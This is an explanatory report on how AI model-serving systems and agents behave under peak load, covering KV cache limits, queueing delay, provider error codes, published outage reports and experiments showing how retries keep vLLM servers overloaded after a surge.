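# How AI agents and services should degrade under peak load and resource exhaustion

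## What runs out when an AI service is overloaded?

A degraded mode is a planned way of running a system with reduced quality, scope or speed when resources are short. For example, a web shop under heavy traffic may stop showing product recommendations so that customers can still pay. AI services need such modes too. Most of them run a large language model, a program trained to continue text, on graphics processors (GPUs) that many customers share. GPUs are expensive, and an operator cannot add more of them immediately. A growing share of the traffic comes from agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly until a task is done, running tools such as a web search or a code interpreter between calls.

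Four things can run out: the service's GPU time, its GPU memory, the customer's quota (the amount of use the provider allows in a given period), and the room available to a single task. That room is limited by the model's context window (the most text it can take into account at once) or by a budget somebody set for the job. Each shortage has different symptoms, some of which can be mistaken for success.

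### One request through the server

*Building Open Source Inference Serving Systems* (Mo, 2026), a Berkeley dissertation by one of the leads of the open-source serving program vLLM, describes the route a request takes. The server first splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. The request then waits in a queue, by default first come, first served, until the GPU has enough free memory for it. In the next stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. Prefill requires heavy computation, and together with the queue it determines how long the user waits for the first word. In the last stage, called decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes.

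Both stages use the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), the GPU memory that holds what the model has computed about the text so far. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. The cache grows with each token and must stay in memory until the answer is finished.

Decoding one request at a time makes poor use of a GPU, because the chip must read all of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from memory for every token. In 2026, Akamai, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, published a test of a small open model with 14 GB of weights on one GPU that reads 480 GB a second. At that rate, a single user can get at most about 34 tokens a second. Batching processes many requests in the same pass, so one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. With 64 users, the same GPU produced about 1,041 tokens a second in total, though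 each user's speed fell to about 16.

Older servers ran fixed batches, so a 10-token answer had to wait for a 200-token answer in the same batch to finish. vLLM and similar programs use continuous batching, which lets requests enter and leave the batch between passes, typically every 20 to 50 milliseconds according to Mo.

### How many requests fit in memory

The KV cache usually decides how large the batch can get. Take Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers with 8 key/value heads each, and a model dimension of 4,096 spread over 32 attention heads, which makes 128 numbers per head. For every token the model stores one key and one value, at 2 bytes per number:

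2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 dimensions × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

A request of 12,000 tokens therefore takes up about 1.57 GB. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the weights need about 16 GB. If working buffers and a safety margin take another 8 GB, 56 GB remain, enough for 35 such requests. Number 36 has to wait, even if the chip has computing power to spare. (Meta's engineers had already economised here. With a separate key/value head for each of the 32 attention heads, the cache would be four times as large.)

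For an agent, 12,000 tokens is modest. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a median input of 70,026 tokens and a median output of 188 across 11.7 million requests from a production platform for general-purpose agents. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a median input of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens for a deployment of the model GLM-5.3. At 70,000 tokens, the Llama example has room for 6 requests instead of 35. This number varies with the model's design, and requests that begin with the same text can share part of their cache.

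Memory is also hard to allocate because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be. Early servers reserved enough for the longest possible answer, and in the worst case Mo cites, they used only about 20% of it. Current servers allocate memory in small blocks as the answer grows. This fits in far more requests, but together they may come to need more memory than the server has. The server then has to preempt one, usually the most recently admitted. It either copies that request's cache to CPU memory or discards it and later starts again from the prompt. The user sees a pause, and in the second case the GPU has to repeat work when capacity is already short.

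### Why waiting time climbs near full use

Little's law connects the number of places with the traffic a server can carry. In any system that is stable over the long run, the average number of requests inside equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request spends there. If a GPU has 35 places and a request occupies one for 20 seconds, the GPU can take 35 / 20 = 1.75 requests a second. If requests stay twice as long, the same GPU can take half as many a second.

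How long a request waits is a separate matter, and here intuition tends to fail. The textbook starting point is the M/M/1 queue, which *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) describes as one server with "memoryless" arrivals and service. Requests come at random around a constant average rate, and how long ago the last one came tells nothing about when the next will. For this queue, the average time from arrival to completion is

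time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a server can handle 10 requests a second, the average response time is 0.2 seconds when 5 arrive each second, 1 second when 9 arrive, and 10 seconds when 9.9 arrive. Going from 9 to 9.9 adds only 10% more traffic but makes the delay ten times longer. This happens because random arrivals come in clumps, and only spare capacity can clear them. Spare capacity falls from half the server's total at 5 requests a second to a hundredth at 9.9. Above 10, the queue keeps growing. At 11 requests a second, the backlog grows by one request every second, so after ten minutes a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits a minute.

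A language-model server differs from the simple model because batching increases its total output as it fills. In Akamai's test, total output rose about thirtyfold between 1 user and 64, so over a long stretch extra users slowed the others somewhat but added hardly any waiting. Once the GPU can't keep up with the prefills, or the cache is full, output stops rising and further requests join a queue, where delay grows much as in the simple model. An operator watching a half-full server may therefore get little warning. Requests also vary enormously in size, which lengthens queues further. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a year-long record of 6.1 billion requests to one inference platform, with prompts ranging from about a hundred tokens to a hundred thousand.

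Total output is a bad measure of how such a server is doing, so engineers use goodput, the rate of answers that arrive complete and in time to be useful. Suppose a server finishes 10 answers a second and its clients stop waiting after 30 seconds. Once 400 requests are in the queue, every answer takes 40 seconds, so goodput is zero even though the server still finishes 10 answers a second. In *TokenFlow*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured a milder form of this problem in SGLang, another widely used serving program. At peak load, the first token often took more than 20 seconds, while requests already in the batch received about 30 tokens a second, roughly twice reading speed, so the GPU was producing text that users could not read yet. Goodput can also stay low after the traffic subsides. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) cites a test in which a ten-minute surge left goodput about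 88% lower afterwards.

### What the caller sees

| What runs out | What the caller sees | Does waiting help? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | Slow answers that report success; later error 503, 529 or 504 | Usually |
| GPU memory | A long wait for the first word, or a pause in mid-answer; later the same errors | Usually |
| The customer's quota | Error 429 | Yes for a per-minute limit, no for exhausted credit |
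| Room in the context window or token budget | A cut-off answer that reports success, or lost history | No |

A slow answer that returns status code 200, which means success, is the hardest of these to notice. In a second experiment on the same GPU, Akamai's engineer let 32 users send prompts of 4,000 tokens each. Together they needed 128,000 tokens of KV cache, but the GPU had room for about 38,800, so only roughly nine requests started within a few seconds. For the rest, the wait for the first token rose to 10, 20 and 30 seconds and levelled off at about 55. The server returned no errors, so a dashboard that counts errors would have shown a healthy service. The test used one cheap GPU with no cap on the number of requests it accepted, and the engineer's remedy was to set one.

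When large providers refuse a request, their error codes distinguish two situations that call for different reactions. Error 429 normally means the customer has exceeded a rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens per period. For an overloaded service, the documentation of OpenAI and of Google's Gemini API lists 503, while Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 529. Google and Anthropic use 504 for a request that timed out.

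The separation is not clean, however. OpenAI also returns a 429, labelled "slow_down", to customers who are within their limits but whose traffic has risen too quickly. Its rule of thumb is that traffic above a million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud's business platform, a 429 can mean that the capacity shared by all customers is overloaded. OpenAI's list of error codes also includes exhausted credit and spending limits among the causes of a 429. Retrying doesn't fix these, so a program that reads only the error code and not the message will sometimes wait in vain.

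OpenAI sets quotas for a whole organisation or project, so one runaway agent can use up the other agents' share. Failed requests count towards the per-minute limit. The maximum answer length that the caller requests also counts if it exceeds the estimated size of the request, so a high maximum uses up quota on tokens that the caller may never receive.

An answer stops partway through if it reaches the length limit set by the caller or fills the context window. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the service still returns such an answer as a successful response, with a field that gives the reason it stopped. A program that does not check this field may pass the fragment on as finished work, and if the cut falls inside an instruction to a tool, the instruction is incomplete. Long-running agents often avoid filling the context window through compaction, which replaces older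 history with a summary and loses detail. Anthropic also warns that when the service streams text as the model produces it, an error can occur after the status code 200 has been sent.

### Why agents are more exposed

A person who gets an error in a chat window presses the button again. An agent makes many calls in a row, often using the result of one call in the next. If each call independently fails with probability 0.5%, and the agent gives up at the first failure, it finishes a task of 200 calls with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

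Retries are standard, and Anthropic's client library makes two by default, but they help less under overload because the second attempt usually meets the same full queue as the first. If the two attempts failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000, and one retry per call would let the task finish 99.5% of the time. If half of the retries fail, the task finishes only 61% of the time. Retries also add to the load, and can keep an overload going after its cause has gone.

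A task of 200 calls would be near the extreme on the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied. The median session (a continuing conversation, which can include several tasks) had 2 requests, the 95th percentile was 76 and the 99th was 250. Single tasks were shorter, and 99% of those started by a user needed no more than 39 requests. A task of 39 calls without retries has an 82% chance of finishing, which is bad but not hopeless. The longest sessions are the most likely to fail, and a failure near the end of one wastes the most work. Although these sessions are few, the longest 5% produced 56% of all requests.

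Long prompts also make agents vulnerable to overload. Nixon and colleagues compared servers under different loads and found that overload mainly delays the first token, especially for long inputs, and barely changes the speed of the text after that. A chat user who asks a short question and gets a long answer notices little of this delay. An agent that sends 70,000 tokens and gets 188 back spends much of its time waiting for the first token, and the delay recurs with every call.

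Agents normally avoid most of that computation because each call repeats the previous one with a little added, so the server can reuse the stored part of the KV cache. In Zheng and colleagues' trace, the median request took 98.1% of its input from the cache. When memory runs short and the server evicts the cache, the agent's next call needs a full prefill, which takes many times as much computation.

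### Why spare capacity does not absorb the bursts

All this matters more because production traffic is unsteady, which makes it harder for an operator to keep a comfortable distance from full use. Nixon and colleagues measured burstiness by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Most of the models on the platform were above 1, the value for purely random arrivals, and the heavily used ones were not reliably steadier than the rest. For many models, busy periods also tended to follow busy periods. This is direct evidence that failures are not independent, because a retry a few seconds later will probably fall into the same busy period.

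*TokenScale* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much reserve capacity a service needs. It defines a burst as any moment when traffic exceeds its own running average over one minute. By that measure, a production trace from Microsoft's Azure cloud was in a burst 47% of the time, for 2.3 seconds on average. A figure near 50% is to be expected, since any fluctuating quantity is above its average about half the time. A more informative result is that, in one trace from the BurstGPT collection, about 25% of requests would still exceed the capacity of a service that always had three times the running average available.

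That figure probably overstates the problem for a large provider. The whole BurstGPT collection, as Nixon and colleagues list it, holds 5.29 million requests over four months, or about one every two seconds, and sparse traffic looks burstier than dense traffic. Pooling also smooths demand. Mo points out that when 16 independent streams share the same hardware, the relative variation of the total falls to a quarter of that of a single stream. This requires the streams to be independent, and they often are not. For one popular model, Nixon and colleagues found many users becoming active in the same period, perhaps because of related accounts or coordinated applications.

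Servers added when a short burst begins come too late to help. A new instance needs 3 to 10 seconds to load the model and start, according to Lai and colleagues, so the average burst in the Azure trace ends before the instance is ready. When they doubled the traffic to a small cluster for four seconds, from 8 requests a second to 16, the wait for the first token exceeded their target almost immediately. Decode reacted more slowly, which leaves some time to prepare for it. Extra servers do help with surges that last minutes or hours, if the operator has free GPUs for them.

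Operators can keep those GPUs ready all the time, but it is expensive. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but the GPUs still drew 80% of their peak power.

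## What do outage reports show about how AI services fail?

Surges in demand, which spare GPUs protect against, explain few of the outages whose causes OpenAI and Anthropic have made public. Both companies post incident reports on their status pages. Of fifteen outages from December 2025 to July 2026 with a reported cause, only two were caused by a simple shortage of capacity.

On 21 January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 users met errors and slow answers for 86 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) attributes this to "insufficient compute capacity allocated to meet demand". On 30 July, some ChatGPT conversations stopped working for 87 minutes because OpenAI had too little capacity for the processing they needed (OpenAI, 2026). Its public API, which other companies' programs use to call its models, kept working.

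Even in these two cases, the companies probably had enough GPUs, but the GPUs were busy with, or reserved for, something else. Anthropic fixed the problem by assigning more servers. OpenAI restored service 21 minutes after it began adding capacity, partly by reallocating what it already had. It now plans to check its reserves "before and after capacity is moved".

In the other thirteen cases, a fault removed capacity or cut users off from it. Anthropic's accounts of such faults are only a few sentences long. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) reports that a software release reduced the company's serving capacity on 14 January. Its *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that, just before that, mismatched settings led the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, to overload some of them. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many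 models* (2025) describes a routing mistake that dropped traffic on its way to the servers, and its *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a poorly performing network between parts of the serving system.

Faults like these can overload a service that has capacity to spare. Suppose ten servers can each handle 10 requests a second, and 80 requests arrive each second. If the traffic is spread evenly, each server gets 8. If a wrong setting sends 30% of the traffic to two of the servers, each of those gets 12 and builds up a queue, while the other eight get 7 each. Users whose requests go to the two overloaded servers see the same delays and errors as in a real shortage.

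The table lists all fifteen outages, with durations taken or calculated from the companies' own times. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Outage | Trigger | What made it worse | What users met | What restored service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 14 Dec 2025 (78 min) | Wrong network routing setting | Not stated | Failed requests to Opus 4.5 and Sonnet models | Reverting the setting |
| Anthropic, 12–13 Jan 2026 (about 2 h in two incidents) | Mismatched server settings | Uneven load balancing | Errors from Opus 4.5 | Correcting the settings |
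| Anthropic, 14 Jan (about 4 h) | Release that reduced capacity | Not stated | Errors from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Rolling back the release |
| Anthropic, 21 Jan (86 min) | Too little capacity allocated | Not stated | Errors and slow answers from Sonnet 4.5 | Adding servers |
| OpenAI, 3 Feb (2 h 53 min) | Configuration change | Login retries | Failed logins and conversations, worst on the Free and Go plans | Switching off the faulty feature |
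| OpenAI, 4 Mar (30 min) | Queued capacity changes ran all at once | Changes rested on outdated information | API errors and delays | Reassigning capacity by hand |
| Anthropic, 26–27 Mar (over 9 h) | Degraded internal network | Not stated | Errors from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Moving the work to healthy infrastructure |
| OpenAI, 20 Apr (1 h 42 min) | Brief fault behind the login system | Little headroom; retries, caching and routing | ChatGPT errors, repeated login prompts | Cutting load, shifting traffic, caching for longer |
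| OpenAI, 2 June (2 h 15 min) | Configuration change that used up shared connections | Many services relied on the same infrastructure | Slow API answers, failed logins, false 429s in Codex | Disabling the change, redirecting traffic |
| OpenAI, 14 July (40 min) | Routing change | Safeguards did not limit the shift | Errors and timeouts on the ChatGPT website | Reverting the change |
| OpenAI, 19 July (57 min) | Maintenance took out a copy of an identity database | Weaker caches, too little automatic failover | Failed conversations, some failed Codex requests | Moving traffic to other regions by hand |
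| OpenAI, 21 July (22 and 10 min) | Unintended maintenance and a database restart | A second, automatic restart | Failed new logins | Completion of the restarts |
| OpenAI, 23 July (6 h 42 min) | Maintenance removed network routes | Automatic attack protection | Errors in ChatGPT, the API, Codex and file features | Restoring the routes, lifting the protection |
| OpenAI, 25 July (51 and 34 min) | Incompatible configuration | Automation installed it again | Errors in ChatGPT, the API and Codex | Two rollbacks and a working block |
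| OpenAI, 30 July (87 min) | Too little capacity for some conversations | Not stated | Failed ChatGPT conversations | Adding and reallocating capacity |

### Login, routing and configuration

In five of these outages, the servers that run the models were short of capacity, and in four, the network or traffic routing failed. The other six, all at OpenAI, involved the services that authenticate users. Neither company traced any of the outages to a fault in a model.

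Login services are a weak point because several products share them. On 25 July, one internal service could no longer retrieve user data, which disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Problems on the model servers can have narrower effects. On 4 March, some models had higher error rates than others, and GPT-4o mini was the worst affected of the major models.

How much a login failure matters depends on what else relies on the failed part. When an identity database restarted on 21 July, new logins failed, but people who had already signed in could carry on, and OpenAI found no direct effect on the models' answers. It has since reduced the login system's dependence on that database. Two days earlier, the loss of a database replica (a live copy) behind an identity service had done more damage. According to OpenAI, the remaining database capacity in that region could not handle the full workload,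 so lookups slowed down or failed. That made the caches, which store recent results, less effective. If the share of lookups a cache answers falls from 90% to 80%, the database behind it gets twice as many.

Ten of the fifteen outages began with a configuration error, a software release or maintenance. A configuration change can reach a whole fleet of servers quickly, whereas hardware tends to fail piece by piece. Testing beforehand does not catch every problem. The change that caused the 3 February outage had passed OpenAI's internal tests but behaved differently in production. After later outages, the company promised to try changes on a small part of the system first and to limit how much traffic one change can move. OpenAI has less control over outside companies, whose maintenance set off three of the July outages.

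### Retries, safeguards and second outages

The initial fault often explains only part of an outage's length. In OpenAI's 3 February outage, most regions recovered within 51 minutes, but one needed another two hours. OpenAI reported that failed logins had led client programs to retry, and that this extra traffic slowed the system that distributes configuration changes. The fix was itself a configuration change, so it reached that region late.

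Much the same happened on 20 April, when a temporary fault hit a login system with little spare capacity. OpenAI found that retries, caching and routing all added to the overload. To reduce the load, its engineers had to combine several measures: switching off changes that increased traffic, gradually moving requests to healthier servers, and letting the login system reuse stored results for longer.

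After the February outage, OpenAI said it would introduce circuit breakers, which temporarily stop calls to a failing service. It again listed better control of retries among its planned improvements in April, on 19 July and on 30 July. The repetition suggests that adding such protection in one place leaves many others exposed, but it doesn't prove that the earlier work failed, because the reports concern different parts of a large system.

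Circuit breakers can themselves contribute to an outage. Before OpenAI's outage of 4 March, a circuit breaker had paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to models. During the pause, other automated systems kept queuing adjustments based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at once and took many of the programs that serve the models offline. OpenAI is adding safeguards to prevent a long pause from ending in one large batch of changes.

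Automation also caused second outages on three days in July. On 21 July it restarted a database that had just recovered. On 25 July a bug kept engineers from properly blocking a faulty configuration, and an automated deployment installed it again. On 23 July services initially recovered after about three and a half hours. The infrastructure provider's protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline) then began dropping traffic in more regions. OpenAI did not explain what triggered the protection, but the traffic returning after the first outage may have looked like an attack.

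In the replica failure of 19 July, automatic failover moved too little traffic out of the affected region. Protective controls then began rejecting some requests to prevent a worse overload, which is called load shedding. Engineers started redirecting traffic 38 minutes after the outage began, and service was back 19 minutes later. Stronger automatic failover would probably have saved much of those 38 minutes, provided the other regions had room for the traffic, so this outage is not a reason to have people handle recovery by hand.

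### Errors that point to the wrong cause

OpenAI's outage of 2 June shows how one fault can look like three unrelated problems. After a configuration change, an internal service kept opening new connections to a shared system and used up capacity that other services needed. Some API requests then waited longer than usual before a model began to process them. ChatGPT users had trouble logging in. Codex returned error 429 to valid requests because the rate-limiting system it relies on had become unhealthy, and OpenAI's software treated the requests as over the limit.

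A false 429 is a particular problem for an agent. A well-designed agent slows down in response, and its owner may look for a runaway process or request a larger quota, but none of this helps if the provider's rate limiter is at fault. OpenAI applied a temporary fix for Codex after about 49 minutes, well before the other services had fully recovered.

Billing can fail in a similar way, so that a customer who has paid for more use still appears to have none left. Outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026), which relays status notices, reports that on 2 December 2026 some of Anthropic's customers stayed blocked after buying credits because the company's systems were slow to apply them.

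On 20 April, some ChatGPT users had to log in again because of a fault in OpenAI's systems. The new logins added load to services that were already struggling, and reducing that load was part of the recovery. OpenAI said it would show such failures as availability errors and stop them from triggering unnecessary logins.

### Outages without a published cause

The companies decide which outages to explain and how fully, so two shortages in fifteen reports don't show how often shortages cause outages. Anthropic's models returned errors for almost three hours on 24 August 2026. The company announced 37 minutes after the errors began that it had identified the cause, but the final entry in its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) doesn't name it. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026), on an incident of 25 February, gives no cause either. OpenAI had deployed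 a fix for a ChatGPT disruption on 1 December but had not named a cause when Schenck (2026) covered it that afternoon in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening*.

Published reports may understate shortages. A company short of GPUs for months can tighten its rate limits or let answers slow down without declaring an incident. A faulty configuration is easier to report because it has a clear beginning and end, and usually a fix that engineers can describe. Six of OpenAI's ten reports date from July, which may reflect a bad month, more thorough reporting, or both.

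The reports are also vague about scale. OpenAI referred to "some users" and falling success rates, but gave no percentage in any of the ten reports. Its status page publishes availability figures, but a notice in OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) warns that these combine all customer tiers, models and types of error. A customer can therefore see high availability while the one model they use is down. Anthropic gave a rare figure during the March outage, when it described an error rate of about 0.4% for Opus 4.6 as still high. These records don't cover answers that arrive but are worse than usual, although Anthropic has reported on some such cases separately.

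Status pages can also lag. On 21 January, Anthropic posted its first notice about 44 minutes after errors began, and in September Notebookcheck observed that user complaints rose before the official entries appeared. An agent that checks only the status page may therefore wrongly conclude that the service is healthy. One company's reports also cannot show how often outages coincide across providers. Several did on 3 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

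### How often calls fail

Datadog sells monitoring software that records the model calls its customers' applications make, so it can see failures from the customer's side. Its *State of AI Engineering*, published in April 2026, draws on data from more than a thousand customers. In February, 5% of the recorded calls ended in an error, and exceeded rate limits caused 60% of those errors. In March, 2% of calls failed, and rate limits caused almost a third of those failures, or nearly 8.4 million.

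Datadog's press release led with the February figures, and *Datadog says AI failures stem mainly from capacity limits* (Tarre, 2026) repeated them. The change between the two months is more informative. Rate-limit errors fell from about 3% of all calls to roughly 0.6%, while other errors fell only from 2% to about 1.4%. A customer's exposure to rate limits can evidently change severalfold within weeks, so neither month is a safe basis for planning.

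An agent task of 39 calls that stops at the first error would finish about 45% of the time at the March failure rate and 14% at the February rate, compared with 82% at the 0.5% rate assumed earlier. In practice, errors probably cluster, so many tasks would have none and others would have a long run of them.

Datadog interprets the rate-limit errors as a sign that model providers have reached capacity. That may be partly right, but Datadog counted 429 responses, which usually reflect a customer's own quota. Some customers could avoid these errors by spreading out their requests or buying a higher limit, even if the provider added no GPUs. Datadog also notes that its customers tend to take software performance unusually seriously. This could bias the figures in either direction, since careful engineers avoid errors but heavy users reach limits more often.

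Ookla, which runs the complaints website Downdetector, defines a day of major disruption as one on which user reports exceed ten times a service's normal volume (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, it counted six such days in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

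Taken literally, the figures mean that Claude had a major disruption on 43% of the days in that quarter. But the comparison with ChatGPT is unfair because each service's threshold depends on its own past. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a service's normal volume of complaints was its median, and ChatGPT produced some of the largest spikes in absolute terms. Claude was growing quickly, and complaints about it averaged 2,830 a day in March, three times the February level. If Ookla calculated the median over all 471 days of its data, a fairly ordinary day in March 2026 could have passed a threshold based partly on Claude's much smaller audience in 2025. Some of the rise from six days to 51 therefore comes from growth in the number of people who complain.

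Ookla's data also include failures at the cloud companies that AI services depend on. A fault at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 reports in the United States, and one at Microsoft's nine days later led to nearly 96,000.

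## Why can an overload outlast the surge that caused it?

Retries prolonged OpenAI's outages of 3 February and 20 April 2026. In the worst case, such an overload sustains itself after its original cause is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this a metastable failure.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times what it can handle. The lookups time out, so no results come back to refill the cache, and it stays empty.

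The restart triggers the outage and may last only a few seconds. The loop between late answers and the empty cache keeps the service down, and engineers have to break that loop separately, for instance by turning traffic away until the cache has filled. The service was already vulnerable because it normally ran at ten times the load it could carry without its cache. Companies accept this risk because avoiding it would mean buying a much larger database.

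Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 failures that fitted the pattern, and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of these failures. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and about 35% were surges in load. The study is not a measure of how common such failures are, because it covered severe outages at companies that publish reports and the researchers often had to judge from sparse descriptions. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon, thought the earlier paper was important but overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known about similar problems.

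In the Twitter case that Huang and colleagues report, a long queue filled one service's memory during a load test. The service then spent more time clearing out unused data, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue further. Operators cut traffic to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the share of successful requests kept falling and recovered only after a restart.

### How retries multiply the load

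*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook for reliability engineers, gives an example of a slight overload. A server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. A second later, clients retry those 100 while another 10,100 arrive, so the server rejects 200, then 300 the second after that. The initial 1% excess keeps growing even though the number of users has not changed.

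A cap on attempts stops this growth, but often at a level far above capacity. Suppose calls arrive at 0.6 times capacity and the client tries each one up to four times. If the answers arrive in time, the client doesn't retry and the load stays at 0.6. If every attempt times out, the load is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity, so most attempts will time out. The same traffic can therefore keep a server healthy or overloaded, and a short surge is enough to push a healthy server into lasting overload.

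Huang and colleagues prove that a system is safe from this as long as

normal load < normal capacity / largest possible amplification

The safe load is 25% of capacity with four attempts per call and 33% with three, the default in OpenAI's and Anthropic's client libraries. Above the safe load, a metastable failure is possible, and it becomes more likely as the load rises and the trigger lasts longer.

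Running GPUs at a quarter of their capacity would be very expensive. Aleksey Charapko, who co-wrote both papers, argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that large systems can reasonably operate in the vulnerable range if their engineers understand the workload and protect the weak components. Engineers can also raise the threshold by limiting retries. If retries can never exceed 10% of first attempts, they multiply the load by at most 1.1, and the safe load rises to 91% of capacity. For services with more complicated behaviour, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulators to predict when a service is vulnerable.

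### A two-minute surge on a language-model server

An overloaded server often keeps working on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. The obvious remedy is to cancel the work when the client disconnects. Google's handbook recommends passing cancellation signals through every layer of a system. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether cancellation lets a language-model server recover.

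The researchers ran vLLM on one Nvidia H100 GPU with three open models in turn: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens and answers about 400. They first measured each model's capacity, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 2.78 calls a second. They then sent calls at 0.6 times capacity for two minutes, 2.7 times for 107 seconds, and 0.6 times again for twelve minutes. The client stopped waiting for an attempt after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, each after a random pause of 0.25 to 3 seconds. A call counted as delivered if the complete answer arrived within 14 minutes, on any attempt.

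With retries on and cancellation off, no call made in the twelve minutes after the surge succeeded on any of the three models. With cancellation on, 12–38% of calls from that period succeeded, but service did not return to normal in any run. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of these successes came after the twelve minutes, when no new calls were arriving.

With retries off, all three models recovered. Qwen2.5-7B took eight to nine minutes, and 72–75% of the calls made after the surge succeeded. Cancellation did help here, cutting recovery to six minutes and raising the success rate to 89–91%.

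With retries on and cancellation off, vLLM completed work at 95–98% of its capacity throughout the collapse, but the clients that had requested that work had already left. Starting two minutes after the surge, each call caused the model to run four separate times on the same prompt, which produced the predicted load of about 2.4 times capacity.

Whether the loop starts depends on how much work the surge leaves behind. At 2.7 times capacity, the backlog grows by 1.7 seconds of work every second and reaches 182 seconds of work after 107 seconds. A call that arrives then cannot be answered within the clients' 120-second deadline. Surges of 1.5 and 2 times capacity leave 54 and 107 seconds of work. All three models recovered from the smaller of these surges despite retries, and all but Qwen2.5-7B recovered from the larger. Zhang and Wang ran each test only once, so the exact boundary is uncertain,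 but the results suggest that the danger begins when clearing the queue would take about as long as the clients' deadline.

### Why cancellation fails

The cancellation signals worked well. In the runs traced in detail, all with Qwen2.5-7B, every recorded abort reached vLLM within half a second of the client disconnecting. The problem is what the client does next.

A call's first attempt joins the back of the queue and waits 120 seconds without reaching the GPU. The client disconnects and vLLM removes the attempt, which takes almost no work. Within three seconds the client retries, and the retry also goes to the back. Because attempts arrive at more than twice the rate the server can handle, the queue grows until the attempts at its front have waited nearly 120 seconds. The retry therefore reaches the GPU just before its own deadline. vLLM starts to process the prompt, the client disconnects,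 and the next retry goes to the back of the queue.

The traces support this account, though Zhang and Wang say only that the traces are consistent with it. The retries that reached the GPU typically started 0.22 to 0.47 seconds before their deadline, but a complete answer took 4.5 seconds even on a lightly loaded server. With vLLM's default settings, about a quarter of the retries never reached the GPU. The server completed less than 1% of the calls it could have handled.

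Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens vLLM computed were for executions it later aborted. vLLM sends prompts to the GPU in steps of up to 8,192 tokens and prepares the next step while the current one runs, so up to two steps may already be under way, and impossible to stop, when an abort arrives. At that step size, these unstoppable steps made up about half of the aborted work. Reducing the step size to 2,048 tokens lowered that share to about a quarter and raised the proportion of calls that succeeded from 13–16% to 22–24%, but service still did not recover. Retries also could not reuse the previous attempt's work, because the cache held only the first 2,000 tokens, which all the prompts shared.

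An operator may not notice any of this, because vLLM's main counter of prompt tokens includes a prompt only once the model has produced the first word of the answer. In the traced runs with cancellation, the counter left out a third to a half of the prompt work. In the last four minutes at the default step size, it left out 86–94%. An autoscaler (software that adds servers as load rises) relying on this counter would badly underestimate the load. vLLM also has a separate counter that includes prompt tokens when a request is admitted to the running batch, so a wide gap between the two counters is a warning sign.

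### What each remedy delivered

Two remedies restored service on all three models by limiting the work that retries create. Zhang and Wang applied them in a proxy, which relays requests between the clients and vLLM.

A retry budget caps retries at a share of first attempts. Here the cap was 10% over the preceding minute, and the proxy refused retries beyond it with error 429 and a Retry-After header, which specifies how long the client should wait before trying again. Coalescing joins a retry to the work already running for the same call. When a client disconnected, the proxy let the execution continue, and the retry received its output from the beginning.

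The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Later calls" are those made at least two minutes after the surge ended.

| Remedy | Did service recover? | Surge calls delivered | Later calls delivered within 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget with cancellation | Yes | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late | 83–90%, the rest late |
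| Coalescing with cancellation after 10 seconds | Yes | 100%, some of them late | 89%, the rest late |

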